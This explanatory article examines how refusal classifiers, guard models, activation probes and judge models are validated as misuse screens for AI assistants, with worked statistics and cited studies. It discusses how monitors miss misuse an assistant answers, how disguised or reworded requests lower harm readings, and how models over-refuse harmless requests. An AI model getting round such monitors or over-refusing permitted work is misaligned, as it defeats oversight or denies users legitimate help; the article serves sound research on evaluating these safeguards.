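# Validating Refusal Classifiers for Screening Misuse Requests to AI Assistants

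## What a refusal classifier detects, and why that is not the same as misuse

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Gemini is a large language model that its developer has trained to carry out users' requests but decline some of them. The worst requests it should decline are misuse requests, which would give real help towards serious harm if fulfilled, however they are worded. Developers and outside auditors want to find the people who send these requests. They cannot read all the traffic, so they use classifiers, which are programs that learn from labelled examples to sort text into categories. Screening means running a classifier over all traffic to pick out requests or accounts for blocking or review.

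A refusal classifier learns from examples of an assistant declining and helping, which are easy to collect because assistants produce them every day. It can recognise refusals almost perfectly and still be a poor guide to misuse. The case for using it as a misuse alarm is that developers train assistants to refuse harmful requests, so a refusal should indicate a harmful request, and several refusals on one account should indicate a person worth a closer look. This reasoning has some merit, but each of its steps can fail.

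Responses fall into three groups. In a refusal, the assistant declines. In compliance, it gives the requested help, even if it adds caveats. In a deflection, it engages with the request but gives nothing usable, as when a user asks for a working phishing email and gets an essay on why phishing succeeds. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, applies the same three labels to responses from Google's Gemma-4-31B model. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) instead classifies responses that comply but add a disclaimer or ethical remarks as partial refusals. Here they count as compliance, since the user still gets the help.

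### Refusal as an alarm: a worked example

Suppose an assistant receives 1,000 requests, 20 of them misuse and 980 harmless. It refuses 12 of the misuse requests and answers the other 8. It also refuses 49 of the harmless ones. Refusing a harmless request is called over-refusal, and it often happens because the request resembles a harmful one.

| | Refused | Answered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse requests | 12 | 8 | 20 |
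| Harmless requests | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| All requests | 61 | 939 | 1,000 |

Suppose every refusal counts as a flag for misuse. The base rate, the share of all screened requests that are misuse, is 20 in 1,000, or 2%. Recall is the share of misuse requests that are flagged, which is 12 of 20, or 60%. The 8 missed requests are false negatives. The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that are flagged, which is 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged requests that are misuse, which is 12 of 61, or about 20%. The other four in five flagged requests are harmless, and that share grows as misuse becomes rarer.

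These figures assume that the classifier recognises every refusal correctly. A better detector would not improve them, because the shortfall comes from the assistant's behaviour. Adjusting the threshold, the score above which most classifiers flag a response, does not help much either. Lowering it usually raises recall and causes more false alarms, but a refusal classifier can flag the 8 answered requests only by mistaking answers for refusals.

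Only those 8 did damage. Karne argues that a safety monitor should be judged by its recall on answered requests, meaning the share it catches of the misuse requests that the assistant would answer, because catching a request that the assistant would refuse anyway adds nothing. By that measure, the refusal alarm catches none of the 8, and it would catch none for any other assistant either.

The argument is strong for a monitor that blocks requests. It is weaker for one that chooses accounts for review, because someone who was refused a nerve agent recipe has still asked for one and may ask again in other words. Flagging refusals could be useful there, provided that the reviewers can tolerate the false alarms.

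### Three kinds of classifier

A refusal detector classifies an assistant's response as a refusal or not. Reuter and Schulze (2023) describe an early example in *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*. They sent ChatGPT 1,706 prompts and labelled each response by hand. Of these prompts, 700 concerned American political figures (poems praising them, criticising them or describing their murder), 985 came from the question site Quora, and 21 came from a newspaper article alleging bias. BERT, a Google language model that researchers often adapt for classification, distinguished refusals from compliance in these responses with 96.5% accuracy. A much simpler statistical model reached 90.6%, relying on expressions such as "cannot", "sorry" and "AI language model". ChatGPT's refusals were formulaic at the time, which made them easy to spot.

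The high accuracy depends on what the two researchers chose to count as a refusal. They had expected responses to fall into two groups but found a continuum, so they first used eight labels and then merged most of them into two. Of the 646 responses finally labeled as refusals, only 346 were outright rejections. Another 215 answered a related but more acceptable question, 61 contradicted something the prompt took for granted, 21 gave the answer while disowning it, and 3 offered ethical advice. If only outright rejections counted, nearly half of the "refusals" would be excluded. The 21 disowned answers were compliance, and many of the 215 look like deflections. Anyone who reuses a refusal detector also adopts labeling decisions like these, usually without seeing them.

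A request classifier uses only the text of a request to predict whether it should be flagged. What it learns to flag depends on its labels, which may record whether an assistant refused the request or whether the request was misuse. Reuter and Schulze trained theirs on refusals. They collected ChatGPT's responses to 10,000 Quora questions, labelled them with their refusal detector, and trained a second classifier to predict from the question whether ChatGPT would refuse. It was right on 75.9% of the 985 hand-labelled questions, but the shares they report imply that ChatGPT complied with roughly 70% of those questions, so always guessing "complied" would have scored about the same. In their simpler model, the words that most strongly predicted refusal included "trump", "muslims", "girls" and "stupid". The classifier had learned which subjects ChatGPT tended to refuse in early 2023, and it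 detected harm only to the extent that ChatGPT's refusals tracked it.

The other version learns from labels of harm, and is called a guard model when it is built from a language model. A recent example is Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, described in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025). Its developers assembled 1.19 million samples, about 41% of them requests and the rest responses, some written by people and many by language models. They labelled the unlabelled samples by combining votes from several of Alibaba's Qwen models, using a small human-labelled set as a reference. Qwen3Guard classifies each request as safe, controversial or unsafe. When it classifies a response, it also reports separately whether the response is a refusal.

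Guard models' training sets vary widely in size. A table in *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for safety evaluation, lists 10,500 samples for Google's ShieldGemma and 1.91 million for PolyGuard. It gives no count for the later versions of Meta's Llama Guard, and outsiders can hardly check what such a model learned.

WildGuard combines a request classifier and a refusal detector. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WildGuard*, trained it on 86,759 items to label separately whether the request is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response refuses. They label refusal separately because of cases like a programmer asking how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). An assistant might explain the command, or it might misread the question and decline to assist with violence. Both responses are harmless, so a harm label alone cannot distinguish them.

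The WildGuard paper also tested a harm classifier as a refusal detector. Llama Guard 2 labels only harm, so its "safe" labels were counted as refusals and its "harmful" labels as compliance. On a test set of tricky responses, its F1 score (which combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 100) was 90.8 for detecting harm and 64.1 for detecting refusal. On harmful requests alone, where the substitution should work best, its refusal score rose to 85.0, still below WildGuard's 93.4.

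Rao and colleagues built WildGuard's training data to address this confusion between harm and refusal. They took both harmful and harmless requests and instructed language models to refuse each one and also to comply with it. The data therefore included many refusals of harmless requests and many answers to harmful ones. Ordinary traffic contains far fewer of either, so a classifier trained on it can learn to treat harm and refusal as the same thing without anyone noticing.

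An activation probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's activations as input instead of the text of a request. Activations are long lists of numbers that the model computes at each token (a word or word fragment) as it processes the request. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on probes now used to detect cyberattack requests in Gemini. In the simplest design, the probe multiplies the activations at each token by learned weights, averages the results over the request to get a score *f*, adds a constant *b*, and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1 with the logistic function σ. It flags the request if σ(*f* + *b*) exceeds the threshold τ.

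The DeepMind team trained its probes on requests labelled as attacks or as harmless, including some harmless ones chosen because they are hard to tell from attacks. The labels do not depend on whether a model refused the request. The probes are attractive because they use activations Gemini already computes, so they add almost no computation. In the team's tests, combining a probe with a full language model that handled the probe's uncertain cases, about 8%, produced fewer errors than using either alone, though the error bars on that comparison are wide.

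### From a refusal to a person's intent

Using refusals to find people who mean harm requires inferring, in turn, that the assistant read the request as harmful, that the request was misuse, and that the user meant harm. The 20% precision in the worked example measures the first two inferences combined, and the example provides no evidence about what the user meant.

A refusal does not show that the assistant read the request as harmful, in part because assistants decline for many reasons. The most thorough catalogue of these reasons, *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024), sorts 8,650 responses, drawn mostly from public collections of training data and chatbot conversations, into 16 categories. Eight cover things the assistant cannot do, such as drawing a picture, multiplying two six-digit numbers reliably, finding the nearest restaurant without knowing where the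 user is, or naming its favourite colour. Seven cover things it should not do, and one of these is an exception for tasks such as translating text that the user supplies. The last category is for responses that turn out not to be refusals.

Even the "should not" refusals vary widely, covering requests for copyrighted song lyrics, for rap with swearing in every line, and for a full solution from a maths tutor whose developer has told it to give only hints. A classifier that detects refusals would flag all of these. Many assistants also decline in one short sentence without giving a reason, so a person has to infer from the request whether the refusal means "cannot" or "should not", and the annotators often disagreed. A detector that sees only the response cannot make that inference. Von Recum and colleagues also found no refusals of the gravest kind in their material, those concerning chemical,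 biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A classifier trained on such a collection would have many examples of refusals about missing restaurants but none involving the requests that worry developers most.

The same paper defines two separate functions. One takes the developer's instructions, the request and the response, and returns whether a refusal occurred. The other takes only the instructions and the request, and returns whether a refusal *should* occur, which is close to what misuse screening needs. It addresses only the first function, on the grounds that the second requires ethical judgements that vary with culture, law and personal view.

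Even if the assistant declined a request because it classed the request as harmful, the request may not be misuse. Developers' policies usually define "harmful" to cover far more than real help towards serious harm. Qwen3Guard's policy, for example, includes insults, copyright violation, false claims about political figures, and requests that merely raise potentially harmful topics.

A classifier's score can depend heavily on the policy it applies. Qwen3Guard has a strict mode, which counts "controversial" requests as unsafe, and a loose mode, which counts them as safe. On the public benchmark ToxicChat, the largest Qwen3Guard model has an F1 score of 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On Aegis, another public benchmark, it scores 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. The model's training is the same in both modes, but the people who labelled the two benchmarks had different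 ideas of what to flag.

Harmful requests are also hard to detect when they resemble legitimate ones, and this problem is worst in fields where attackers and defenders ask for the same things. Kramár and colleagues chose cyberattacks as their test case partly because harmful requests there look very much like the everyday, valuable requests of people who defend computer systems.

The last inference, from a misuse request to a user who means harm, can fail because a misuse request is defined as one whose fulfilment would help towards serious harm, whatever the user intends. A security engineer testing her own employer's network may send exactly the same request as a criminal. A malicious person can also ask harmless questions.

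The Quora data suggest that refusals follow intent only loosely. Quora had marked some questions as insincere, meaning that the asker wanted to shock, offend or make a point. Reuter and Schulze found that ChatGPT complied with 93% of the sincere questions and 53% of the insincere ones, so it refused the insincere ones more often, under their broad definition of refusal. But it declined a sincere question about how destructive a bomb made from all the world's uranium would be, and it answered an insincere one about whether America exists. Insincerity is also much milder than intent to harm, and none of these datasets has comparable labels for intent to harm.

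### Harm and refusal inside the model

Researchers can also test directly whether a refusal means the model represented the request as harmful, by looking at its activations. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* with three openly available, modest-sized chat models, Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen2. They recorded activations at the end of the user's text and at the end of the formatting that the system adds after it.

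At each point they averaged the activations for harmful requests that the model refused and for harmless requests that it accepted, which gave two centres. They could then place any other request by a simple difference,

s(h) = cos(h, centre of refused harmful requests) − cos(h, centre of accepted harmless requests),

where h is the activation and cos measures how nearly two lists of numbers point the same way. A positive score puts the request nearer the refused harmful ones.

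Harmless requests that the model refused and harmful ones that it accepted help separate harmfulness from refusal. At the end of the user's text, these requests mostly grouped by harmfulness, with the refused harmless requests near other harmless ones. At the end of the added formatting, the same requests grouped by whether the model refused.

The evidence so far is correlational. To test causation, Zhao and colleagues computed a "harmfulness direction" and a "refusal direction", each the difference between two average activations, and added one or the other to the model's activations while it processed a request. Adding either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests. On Llama 3, the harmfulness direction made the model refuse up to 94% of them, and the refusal direction made it refuse all of them. The harmfulness direction was much less effective on the other two models. The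 two directions had little in common, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1 on Llama 2.

Another test added a question after each harmless request, asking whether the request could cause harm. The correct answer was "Certainly" for a harmful request and "No" for a harmless one. Pushing the model along the harmfulness direction changed its answer to "Certainly", while pushing it along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". The refusal push made the model more inclined to say no, but did not change how it classed the request.

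The finding makes refusal an unreliable sign of whether the assistant recognised harm. A classifier built on the harmfulness reading alone, which the paper calls Latent Guard, correctly passed between 78.5% and 100% of the refused harmless requests, depending on the model. When these models over-refused, then, the refusal usually did not reflect a reading of harm. Latent Guard also flagged 93.9% of the harmful requests that Llama 2 had accepted, but only 59.3% on Llama 3 and 54.6% on Qwen2. The absence of a refusal is therefore poor evidence that the model detected no harm, although on Llama 3 and Qwen2 the harmfulness reading also missed over two-fifths of the harmful requests the models accepted.

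"Harmful" here means close to the benchmark examples that the researchers used to compute their centres, which is narrower than misuse. The harm reading also depends on wording. Some persuasive rewording lowered it in Zhao and colleagues' tests, and Karne found that on the newer Gemma model it falls as a request becomes less explicit, even when the aim stays the same. Replacing refusal with the internal reading would therefore not solve the problem.

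An external guard model can make the same mistakes as the assistant. Llama Guard 3, which reads only the text, correctly judged only half of the harmless requests that Llama 3 and Qwen2 had refused. A guard's agreement with a refusal therefore doesn't confirm that the request was harmful, since the same surface features may well have misled both models.

### What it would take to trust the score

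Validity is evidence that a score supports a particular use, so a refusal classifier's score can be valid for one purpose and invalid for another. Reuter and Schulze wanted to describe what ChatGPT declines to do, and a detector that recognises refusals with 96.5% accuracy was nearly all they needed. The same is true for a developer who wants to measure over-refusal on a list of requests already known to be harmless. In both cases the aim is to learn how the assistant behaves, and its responses are direct evidence of that.

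A misuse screen is used to assess requests, and often the people making them, so accuracy at recognising refusals is only part of the evidence needed. The developer also has to show that people agree on which requests are misuse, that the classifier catches such requests when the wording hides their aim, and that enough of the requests it flags are misuse, given how often misuse occurs in practice.

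## Labelling responses and checking the labels against people

Every figure in a validation study depends on labels. A developer has to know which responses refused and which complied before she can measure how many refusals a detector found or how many misuse requests her assistant answered. Language models now do much of this labelling, because there is too much of it for people. Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, asked 32 language models to design toxic proteins and had about 20,000 responses to sort. Researchers call a language model used this way a judge, and its labels need checking against human labels as much as those from a keyword list do.

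The developer first writes the labelling rules, then draws a sample of responses and has at least two people label it without seeing each other's answers. She measures how much they agree before comparing the classifier's labels with theirs, one class at a time.

### Writing the rules

*The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026) prints its annotators' instructions in full. Annotators essentially had to answer one question: "Did the model give the person what they asked for?" They had to ignore whether the response was dangerous and whether the assistant should have given it. This suits a refusal detector, which is meant only to describe the response. An annotator who also considers the danger may judge a bland answer to a frightening request to be worse than it is.

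The annotators chose among six answers. "Gave" counts as compliance and "refused" as refusal. "Partly" and "sidestepped" both count as deflection, but differ in whether the response talks around the topic or answers a different question. "Nonsense" and "blank" need separate labels because a developer who counts garbled or empty responses as refusals will think the assistant is more careful than it is.

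Most responses are easy under any scheme. The rules earn their keep on the following cases.

A response that gives a disclaimer and then the harmful content counts as compliance. Under Bin Safi's "gave" criterion, so does help that is brief or common knowledge. Help inside a story or a mock historical account also counts, because the annotator labels what the text contains, regardless of its form.

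A sanitised answer is a deflection. The assistant might explain how to protect card data when asked how to steal it, or answer only the harmless parts of a question without mentioning the rest. Bin Safi first ran a 100-response round with only four labels, but abandoned it when the annotators' notes showed that neither kind of sanitised answer clearly fit any of them. Two of the six labels were added as a result, which is a good reason to run a pilot round.

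Annotators also disagree about clarifying questions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a user asks where to take a friend for dinner and the model asks what food the friend likes. The study's annotators could not agree on whether this was a refusal. In the three-way scheme it is a deflection, since it engages with the request but gives nothing usable yet. But the assistant would probably have helped in its next message, so annotators should mark such responses separately and, where the conversation continues, label the assistant's next message as well.

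The label for a partly helpful response depends on what it offers besides the apology. In another of Joad and colleagues' cases, a user wants to annihilate the bed bugs in his house. The model says that as an AI it can't give specific pest control advice, then offers general information. The response is compliance if that information would help him get rid of the bed bugs, and deflection if it would not. Under Bin Safi's instructions, the test is whether the response gives anything usable, and one that defines the activity, explains why people do it, or lists the first step and stops does not.

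A model may misread an encoded request and unintentionally answer a different question. Bin Safi's annotators labelled such responses "nonsense" and reserved "sidestepped" for cases where the model understood the request but answered something else. Some models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and occasionally they refuse in the reasoning and leave the visible answer empty. Bin Safi counts these responses as refusals by a fixed rule, which decided 123 of 900 responses for one small Microsoft model.

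A response that sympathises with the user but declines the request is still a refusal. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) studied requests for help in evading rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate. They recorded whether each response helped, refused outright or deflected, and separately whether it recognised the user's reasons for breaking the rule. In 57.5% of cases the models engaged with those reasons but still declined. An annotator who could give only one label might rate such a response as less of a refusal because it was sympathetic.

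### Drawing the sample and labelling it blind

Refusals vary by model and topic, so the developer should group the responses by both and sample at random within each group. Quan and colleagues sampled 200 responses across all 32 of their models, about six per model, but every request concerned toxins. Their sample therefore cannot show how the same judge would handle refusals on other topics, such as malware.

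Proportional sampling wastes labelling effort when one class is common. Bin Safi used a reference judge's labels to draw more heavily from the rarer classes, then weighted each response by the number it stood for. But in one of the two sets, 18 refusals stood for 644, so each counted for almost 36 responses, and one annotator mistake among them would move the estimate for the whole set of 900 by about four percentage points. After weighting, the 89 labelled responses in that set carried as much information as 33 drawn evenly.

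Labellers should not know which model wrote a response, how the classifier labelled it, or what the researchers hope to find. Bin Safi used four volunteers from outside the project who did not know the hypotheses and labelled the responses in spreadsheets, in random order. They were warned that some kinds of reply were more common in the sample than in reality, so any impression of how often the model did something would be wrong. For each response, they saw the harmful request in plain words, the disguised version the model had received, and the reply. They also wrote a one-line reason for each label and marked doubtful cases "unsure". Bin Safi estimates that a hundred responses took about 75 minutes to label.

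The three annotators in Joad and colleagues' paper were authors themselves. They worked independently, but they knew what the labels were for and needed the classifier to work.

### Cohen's kappa

Two people who label at random will still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa takes that part out:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of responses on which the two agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance.

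Quan and colleagues' two annotators agreed on 181 of the 200 responses (90.5%). They settled the other 19 by discussion, and the final labels were 94 refusals and 106 cases of compliance. If each annotator used the two labels in roughly those proportions, they would agree by chance on about 0.47² + 0.53² = 0.50 of the responses. Kappa is then (0.905 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.81, the figure in the paper.

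Bin Safi's annotators agreed less often, but did almost as well after correcting for chance. Two of them labelled the same 40 responses from one model and agreed on 85.0%, which gives a kappa of 0.80. They had six labels to choose from, so chance alone would have produced agreement on only about a quarter of the responses. On the other model's responses, agreement was 78.9% and kappa was 0.70. These estimates are imprecise because there were so few responses, and the 95% interval around the 0.80 runs from 0.64 to 0.93.

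The developer can judge how clear her labelling rules are by measuring agreement between people who apply them. If two careful people reach a kappa of only 0.4, no classifier can do well against their labels, and she should rewrite the rules before testing anything.

### Comparing the classifier with people, class by class

The oldest way to detect refusals automatically is to look for stock phrases. Quan and colleagues tested a matcher that labels a response a refusal if it contains any of 31 phrases, such as "I'm sorry" and "As an AI", taken from HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests. Measured against the human consensus, its precision on refusals was 93.0%, but its recall was 56.4%.

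Those two percentages and the class sizes are enough to rebuild the whole table. Recall of 56.4% on 94 refusals means the matcher found 53 and missed 41. Since those 53 make up 93.0% of the responses it labelled as refusals, it labelled 57 in total, 4 of them wrongly.

| | People: refusal | People: compliance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matcher: refusal | 53 | 4 | 57 |
| Matcher: compliance | 41 | 102 | 143 |
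| Total | 94 | 106 | 200 |

Accuracy is (53 + 102) / 200 = 77.5%. Chance agreement is (57/200 × 94/200) + (143/200 × 106/200) = 0.134 + 0.379 = 0.513, so kappa is (0.775 − 0.513) / (1 − 0.513) = 0.54. Accuracy and kappa both match the published values. The matcher's precision for compliance (102/143 = 71.3%) and its recall (102/106 = 96.2%) also match published figures, which the calculation did not use.

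The matcher labels 57 of the 200 responses as refusals, a rate of 28.5%, while the true rate in the sample is 47%. It misses 41 refusals and wrongly labels only 4 other responses as refusals, so its errors do not cancel out. A researcher who trusted it would conclude that these models refuse far less than they do. Neither accuracy nor kappa reveals this bias, because both treat the two kinds of error alike.

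Accuracy also makes a classifier look better than it is when one class is rare. If the matcher kept the same error rates on ordinary traffic in which only 5% of responses were refusals, its accuracy would rise to 94%, mostly from correctly labelling compliant responses, while kappa would fall to 0.46. The matcher would still miss more than two in five refusals.

Quan and colleagues tested two judges on the same 200 responses. One was OpenAI's GPT-4o, given instructions but no special training. The other, from the refusal benchmark SORRY-Bench, was a small Mistral model trained on human refusal labels. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages in the same way.

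| | Refusals found (of 94) | Compliance called refusal (of 106) | Refusal rate it reports | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matcher | 53 | 4 | 28.5% | 77.5% | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o | 84 | 2 | 43% | 94.0% | 0.88 |
| SORRY-Bench judge | 87 | 13 | 50% | 90.0% | 0.80 |

GPT-4o was the most accurate, but Quan and colleagues chose the SORRY-Bench judge because it runs on a single graphics processor at almost no cost and its kappa of 0.80 against the consensus is close to the 0.81 between their annotators. Its estimate of the refusal rate is also the closest to the true rate, though partly by luck, since its 7 missed refusals offset about half of its 13 false ones.

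The 13 compliant responses that the judge labelled as refusals make up 12% of the compliant responses in the sample. If the judge had made this mistake at the same rate on every model, then for a model that never refused, it would have labelled about 77 of the 631 responses as refusals. But it reported a refusal rate of 0.0% for ten of the 32 models. Its mistakes must therefore come mainly from the other models, and six responses per model are too few to show which ones.

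Refusals are also more common in the sample (47%) than in the benchmark, where the refusal rates that Quan and colleagues publish for the 32 models average about 20%. They do not explain the gap. If the judge's error rates stayed the same, a refusal rate of 20% would lower its kappa to about 0.69.

They tested how far the judge's mistakes could distort their main result, the share of requests that yield a protein that looks biologically plausible and that software predicts to be toxic. In 10,000 simulated trials, they flipped labels at the error rates found in the sample, and the result moved by at most 1.5 percentage points. The change was small partly because a refusal mislabelled as compliance usually contains no protein sequence, so a later stage of the test discards it. Such errors could matter more in a misuse screen that acts directly on the label, because no later stage would discard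 them.

### Other checks against people

Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, ran a smaller comparison on a version of Meta's Llama that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained to reason before answering. They labelled its responses to 50 harmful instructions by hand. Phrase matching agreed with the hand labels on 68% of the responses, and a version of Meta's Llama Guard agreed on 86%. Phrase matching identified every response that was not a refusal but only 36% of the refusals. These figures fit a sample of 25 refusals and 25 other responses, so phrase matching found 9 refusals and would have given a refusal rate of 18% when the true rate was 50%. Llama Guard found 21 of the 25 refusals and wrongly labelled 3 other responses as refusals. Because the classes are equal, chance agreement is one half, and kappa is 0.36 for phrase matching and 0.72 for Llama Guard.

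Yang and colleagues conclude that stock phrases are less reliable for reasoning models, but their sample is too small to be strong evidence. With 25 refusals, a recall of 36% is compatible with a true value from about 20% to 55%, which overlaps the range around Quan and colleagues' 56.4%. Yang and colleagues also report no second annotator, so the reliability of their human labels is unknown. Still, both studies find high precision and poor recall, which makes sense for a list written for an earlier generation of models. Reuter and Schulze found ChatGPT's refusals formulaic in early 2023, and a list of stock phrases misses refusals that don't follow the formula.

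The guard model's 86% is weak evidence that Llama Guard would work as a general refusal detector, because every instruction in the test was harmful. WildGuard had already shown that a harm label is a much poorer substitute for a refusal label when the test includes both harmful and harmless requests.

Joad and colleagues checked WildGuard on harder material. They collected responses to the 450 prompts of XSTest, a public test set that mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that look similar. WildGuard agreed with the human consensus on 96.3% of responses (kappa 0.93), and phrase matching agreed on 90.0% (kappa 0.80). The three annotators agreed with one another on 89.7% to 95.3% of responses (kappa 0.79 to 0.91), less often than WildGuard agreed with the consensus.

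It does so because the consensus covers only the 401 responses that all three annotators labelled the same way. Over all 450, with the majority label as the standard, WildGuard's agreement drops to 89.5%, almost the same as the SORRY-Bench judge's 90.0%, which Quan and colleagues measured without discarding any responses. Dropping contested responses is a reasonable way to test whether a classifier labels the clear ones correctly, but the result is not comparable with a kappa between people who had to label every response.

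The two percentages also imply that WildGuard matched the majority on only about 17 of the 49 contested responses, fewer than random guessing would be expected to match. Joad and colleagues describe these as ambiguous cases of partial compliance rather than systematic errors. They are ambiguous, but a classifier that goes against the majority on two thirds of them is biased, and in every contested example the paper prints, the bias is towards calling the response a refusal. One of these examples is the dinner question, so a developer who uses WildGuard to measure over-refusal would count an assistant that asks a friendly follow-up question as having refused.

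*Blind Refusal* used GPT-5.4 as the judge to classify responses from 18 model configurations. Pattison and colleagues withheld the name of the model behind each response, a sensible precaution against a judge that favours models from its own family. They report that preliminary tests with another judge, Claude Opus 4.6, gave similar results. This agreement shows that the result does not depend on a quirk of one judge, but it cannot replace a check against human labels, because both models may make the same mistakes in distinguishing refusal from deflection.

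Judges can also fail to return a label, because the material they read is often the kind that safeguards block. In two of Bin Safi's sets, the reference judge's provider blocked 3 of 900 responses and 1 of 900. Losses this rare are harmless, but if they were common they would mainly affect the most explicit responses. A validation study should therefore count unlabelled responses separately and never assign them to another class.

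### Eight judges, the same responses

The checks described so far compare one or two labellers with people. Bin Safi compared eight judges with one another on identical text, and they disagreed much more than any of the accuracies above would suggest.

The study disguised each of 100 harmful requests in nine published ways. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Google's Gemma-3-12B each answered all 900 prompts. Eight judges from five organisations followed the same written instructions to label every response as refusal, deflection (which Bin Safi calls "evasive"), compliance or gibberish. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was the reference judge, and its label for each response was the majority of three attempts.

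The share of Qwen responses labelled as compliance ranged from 1.0% when Meta's Llama-3.1-8B was the judge to 24.8% when OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was. A safety team could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model depending on its choice of judge. The share labelled as non-refusals varied far less in relative terms, from 38.4% to 61.4%.

On the Gemma responses, Llama-3.1-8B agreed with the reference judge on 78.0% of the 900 and never used the compliance label at all.

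| Judge (Gemma responses) | Refusal | Deflection | Compliance | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 720 | 180 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 558 | 334 | 8 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 610 | 239 | 51 | 0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 637 | 196 | 67 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (reference) | 644 | 121 | 128 | 7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 584 | 155 | 161 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 591 | 144 | 164 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 607 | 114 | 179 | 0 |

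The 78% agreement was possible because the reference judge called 71.6% of the 900 responses refusals, so labelling every response a refusal would have given 71.6% agreement. The kappa of 0.45 is some warning of this, but errors spread evenly over all the classes could produce the same kappa. Here the errors were concentrated in the compliance class. Llama-3.1-8B missed all 128 responses that the reference judge called compliance, labelling 96 of them deflections and 32 refusals.

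Accurate labels matter for misuse screening because computing recall on answered requests requires knowing which requests were answered. A developer relying on Llama-3.1-8B to label responses would have concluded that Gemma answered none of the 900 requests and that a monitor had nothing to catch.

Bin Safi traces the collapse to the wording of the rules. They describe deflection as retreating into fiction, role-play or an educational overview without giving usable detail, and several of the disguises are requests for those forms. A small judge that has to reply with a single word seems to match the form and overlook the content. Across the two sets, the reference judge labelled 41 of the responses written as fiction as compliance, and Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B recognised none of them. The explanation is plausible but untested, as nobody has rewritten the rules to see whether the collapse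 goes away. Judge size alone does not account for the collapse. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b found slightly more compliance than the larger gpt-oss model, and Bin Safi withdrew an earlier claim that bigger judges do better.

Anyone who publishes a judge's agreement should also report how often the judge used each label, as the table above does. If a judge labelled 180 responses as deflections and none as compliance, a person should read some of those deflections. When several judges have labelled the same responses, Bin Safi's rule gives a fixed procedure for comparing their label counts. It leaves out any judge that agrees with the reference no more often than always giving the same label would. For each class, it then takes the second-highest count among the remaining judges and flags any judge that used the label no more than a third as often.

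For compliance in the table, the second-highest count is 164, so the cut-off is just under 55. The rule flags Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. It uses the second-highest count so that one judge labelling too many responses as compliance doesn't raise the cut-off. One hosted model of similar size labelled 435 of the 900 Qwen responses as compliance, and a cut-off based on that count would have wrongly flagged Llama-3.3-70B, which is an adequate judge.

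The rule is crude, though. Qwen3-8B's 51 falls just under the cut-off and Llama-3.3-70B's 67 just over it, yet Llama-3.3-70B recognised only 60 of the 128 compliant responses. The rule also applies only when a class makes up at least a tenth of the responses, so it could not be used on another set in which no judge found that much compliance. Because it only compares judges with one another, it flags none of them if they all undercount compliance.

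The reference judge seems to label fewer responses as compliance than people do. On the small weighted samples described earlier, Bin Safi's volunteers put compliance at 27.1% for Qwen and 28.2% for Gemma, compared with the judge's 16.5% and 14.9% for the same responses. Of 39 Qwen responses that the judge had labelled deflections, the main annotator labelled 13 as compliance. The interval for the volunteers' Gemma estimate runs from 18.8% to 40.8%, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but its direction is the same for both models.

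Changing the rules after labelling had begun moved the results about as much as changing the judge. With Claude Opus 5 judging the Qwen responses, the share that were not refusals started at 42.3%. Bin Safi then ruled that a sanitised answer, such as the advice on protecting card data, counts as a deflection instead of a refusal, which added 8.9 points. The rule on empty answers subtracted 0.8 points, and reconciling the judge's three separate sessions added 8.2, bringing the share to 58.7% with no change to the responses themselves. Compliance rose only from 21.8% to 22.0%, because all of these decisions were about whether a response was a refusal or a deflection. A refusal rate reported alone therefore depends on labelling decisions that readers cannot see, while a compliance rate depends more on the choice of judge.

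The study is a preprint by a single independent researcher, Bin Safi, who acknowledges that its reference labels come from another judge and are not ground truth. The last step of the rule changes is the weakest, because the judge had been told which way its earlier labels leaned. The test also covers only general-purpose models replying with one word. It leaves out classifiers trained for the task, such as WildGuard and the SORRY-Bench judge, which did well when checked against human labels in the studies above. Even without ground truth, the disagreement among the eight judges shows that some of them are wrong, since they all read the same responses under the same rules.

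Individual labels can also change while the overall compliance rate stays nearly constant. The reference judge labelled each Qwen response three times, and its labels disagreed on 12.1% of responses. The compliance rate varied by only 0.4 points between passes because the changes cancelled out. That is stable enough for comparing two assistants, but a decision about whether to review a particular account could depend on a response whose label was inconsistent.

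### What a correct label leaves open

High agreement with people means that a label describes the response as a careful reader would. It doesn't show whether the request was harmful, because none of the annotators in these studies had to judge that. In Quan and colleagues' test, every request was for a toxin, so harmfulness was never in question. In XSTest, many of the requests are harmless. A detector that labels the reply to the bed bug question a refusal is correct, but the assistant should have helped the householder.

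*Blind Refusal* includes requests to evade rules such as a housing policy that discriminates against families or a workplace rule that an employer changed retroactively. Models refused 75.4% of these requests. Even if GPT-5.4 labelled every refusal correctly, a screen that treated refusals as signs of misuse would flag three-quarters of these users.

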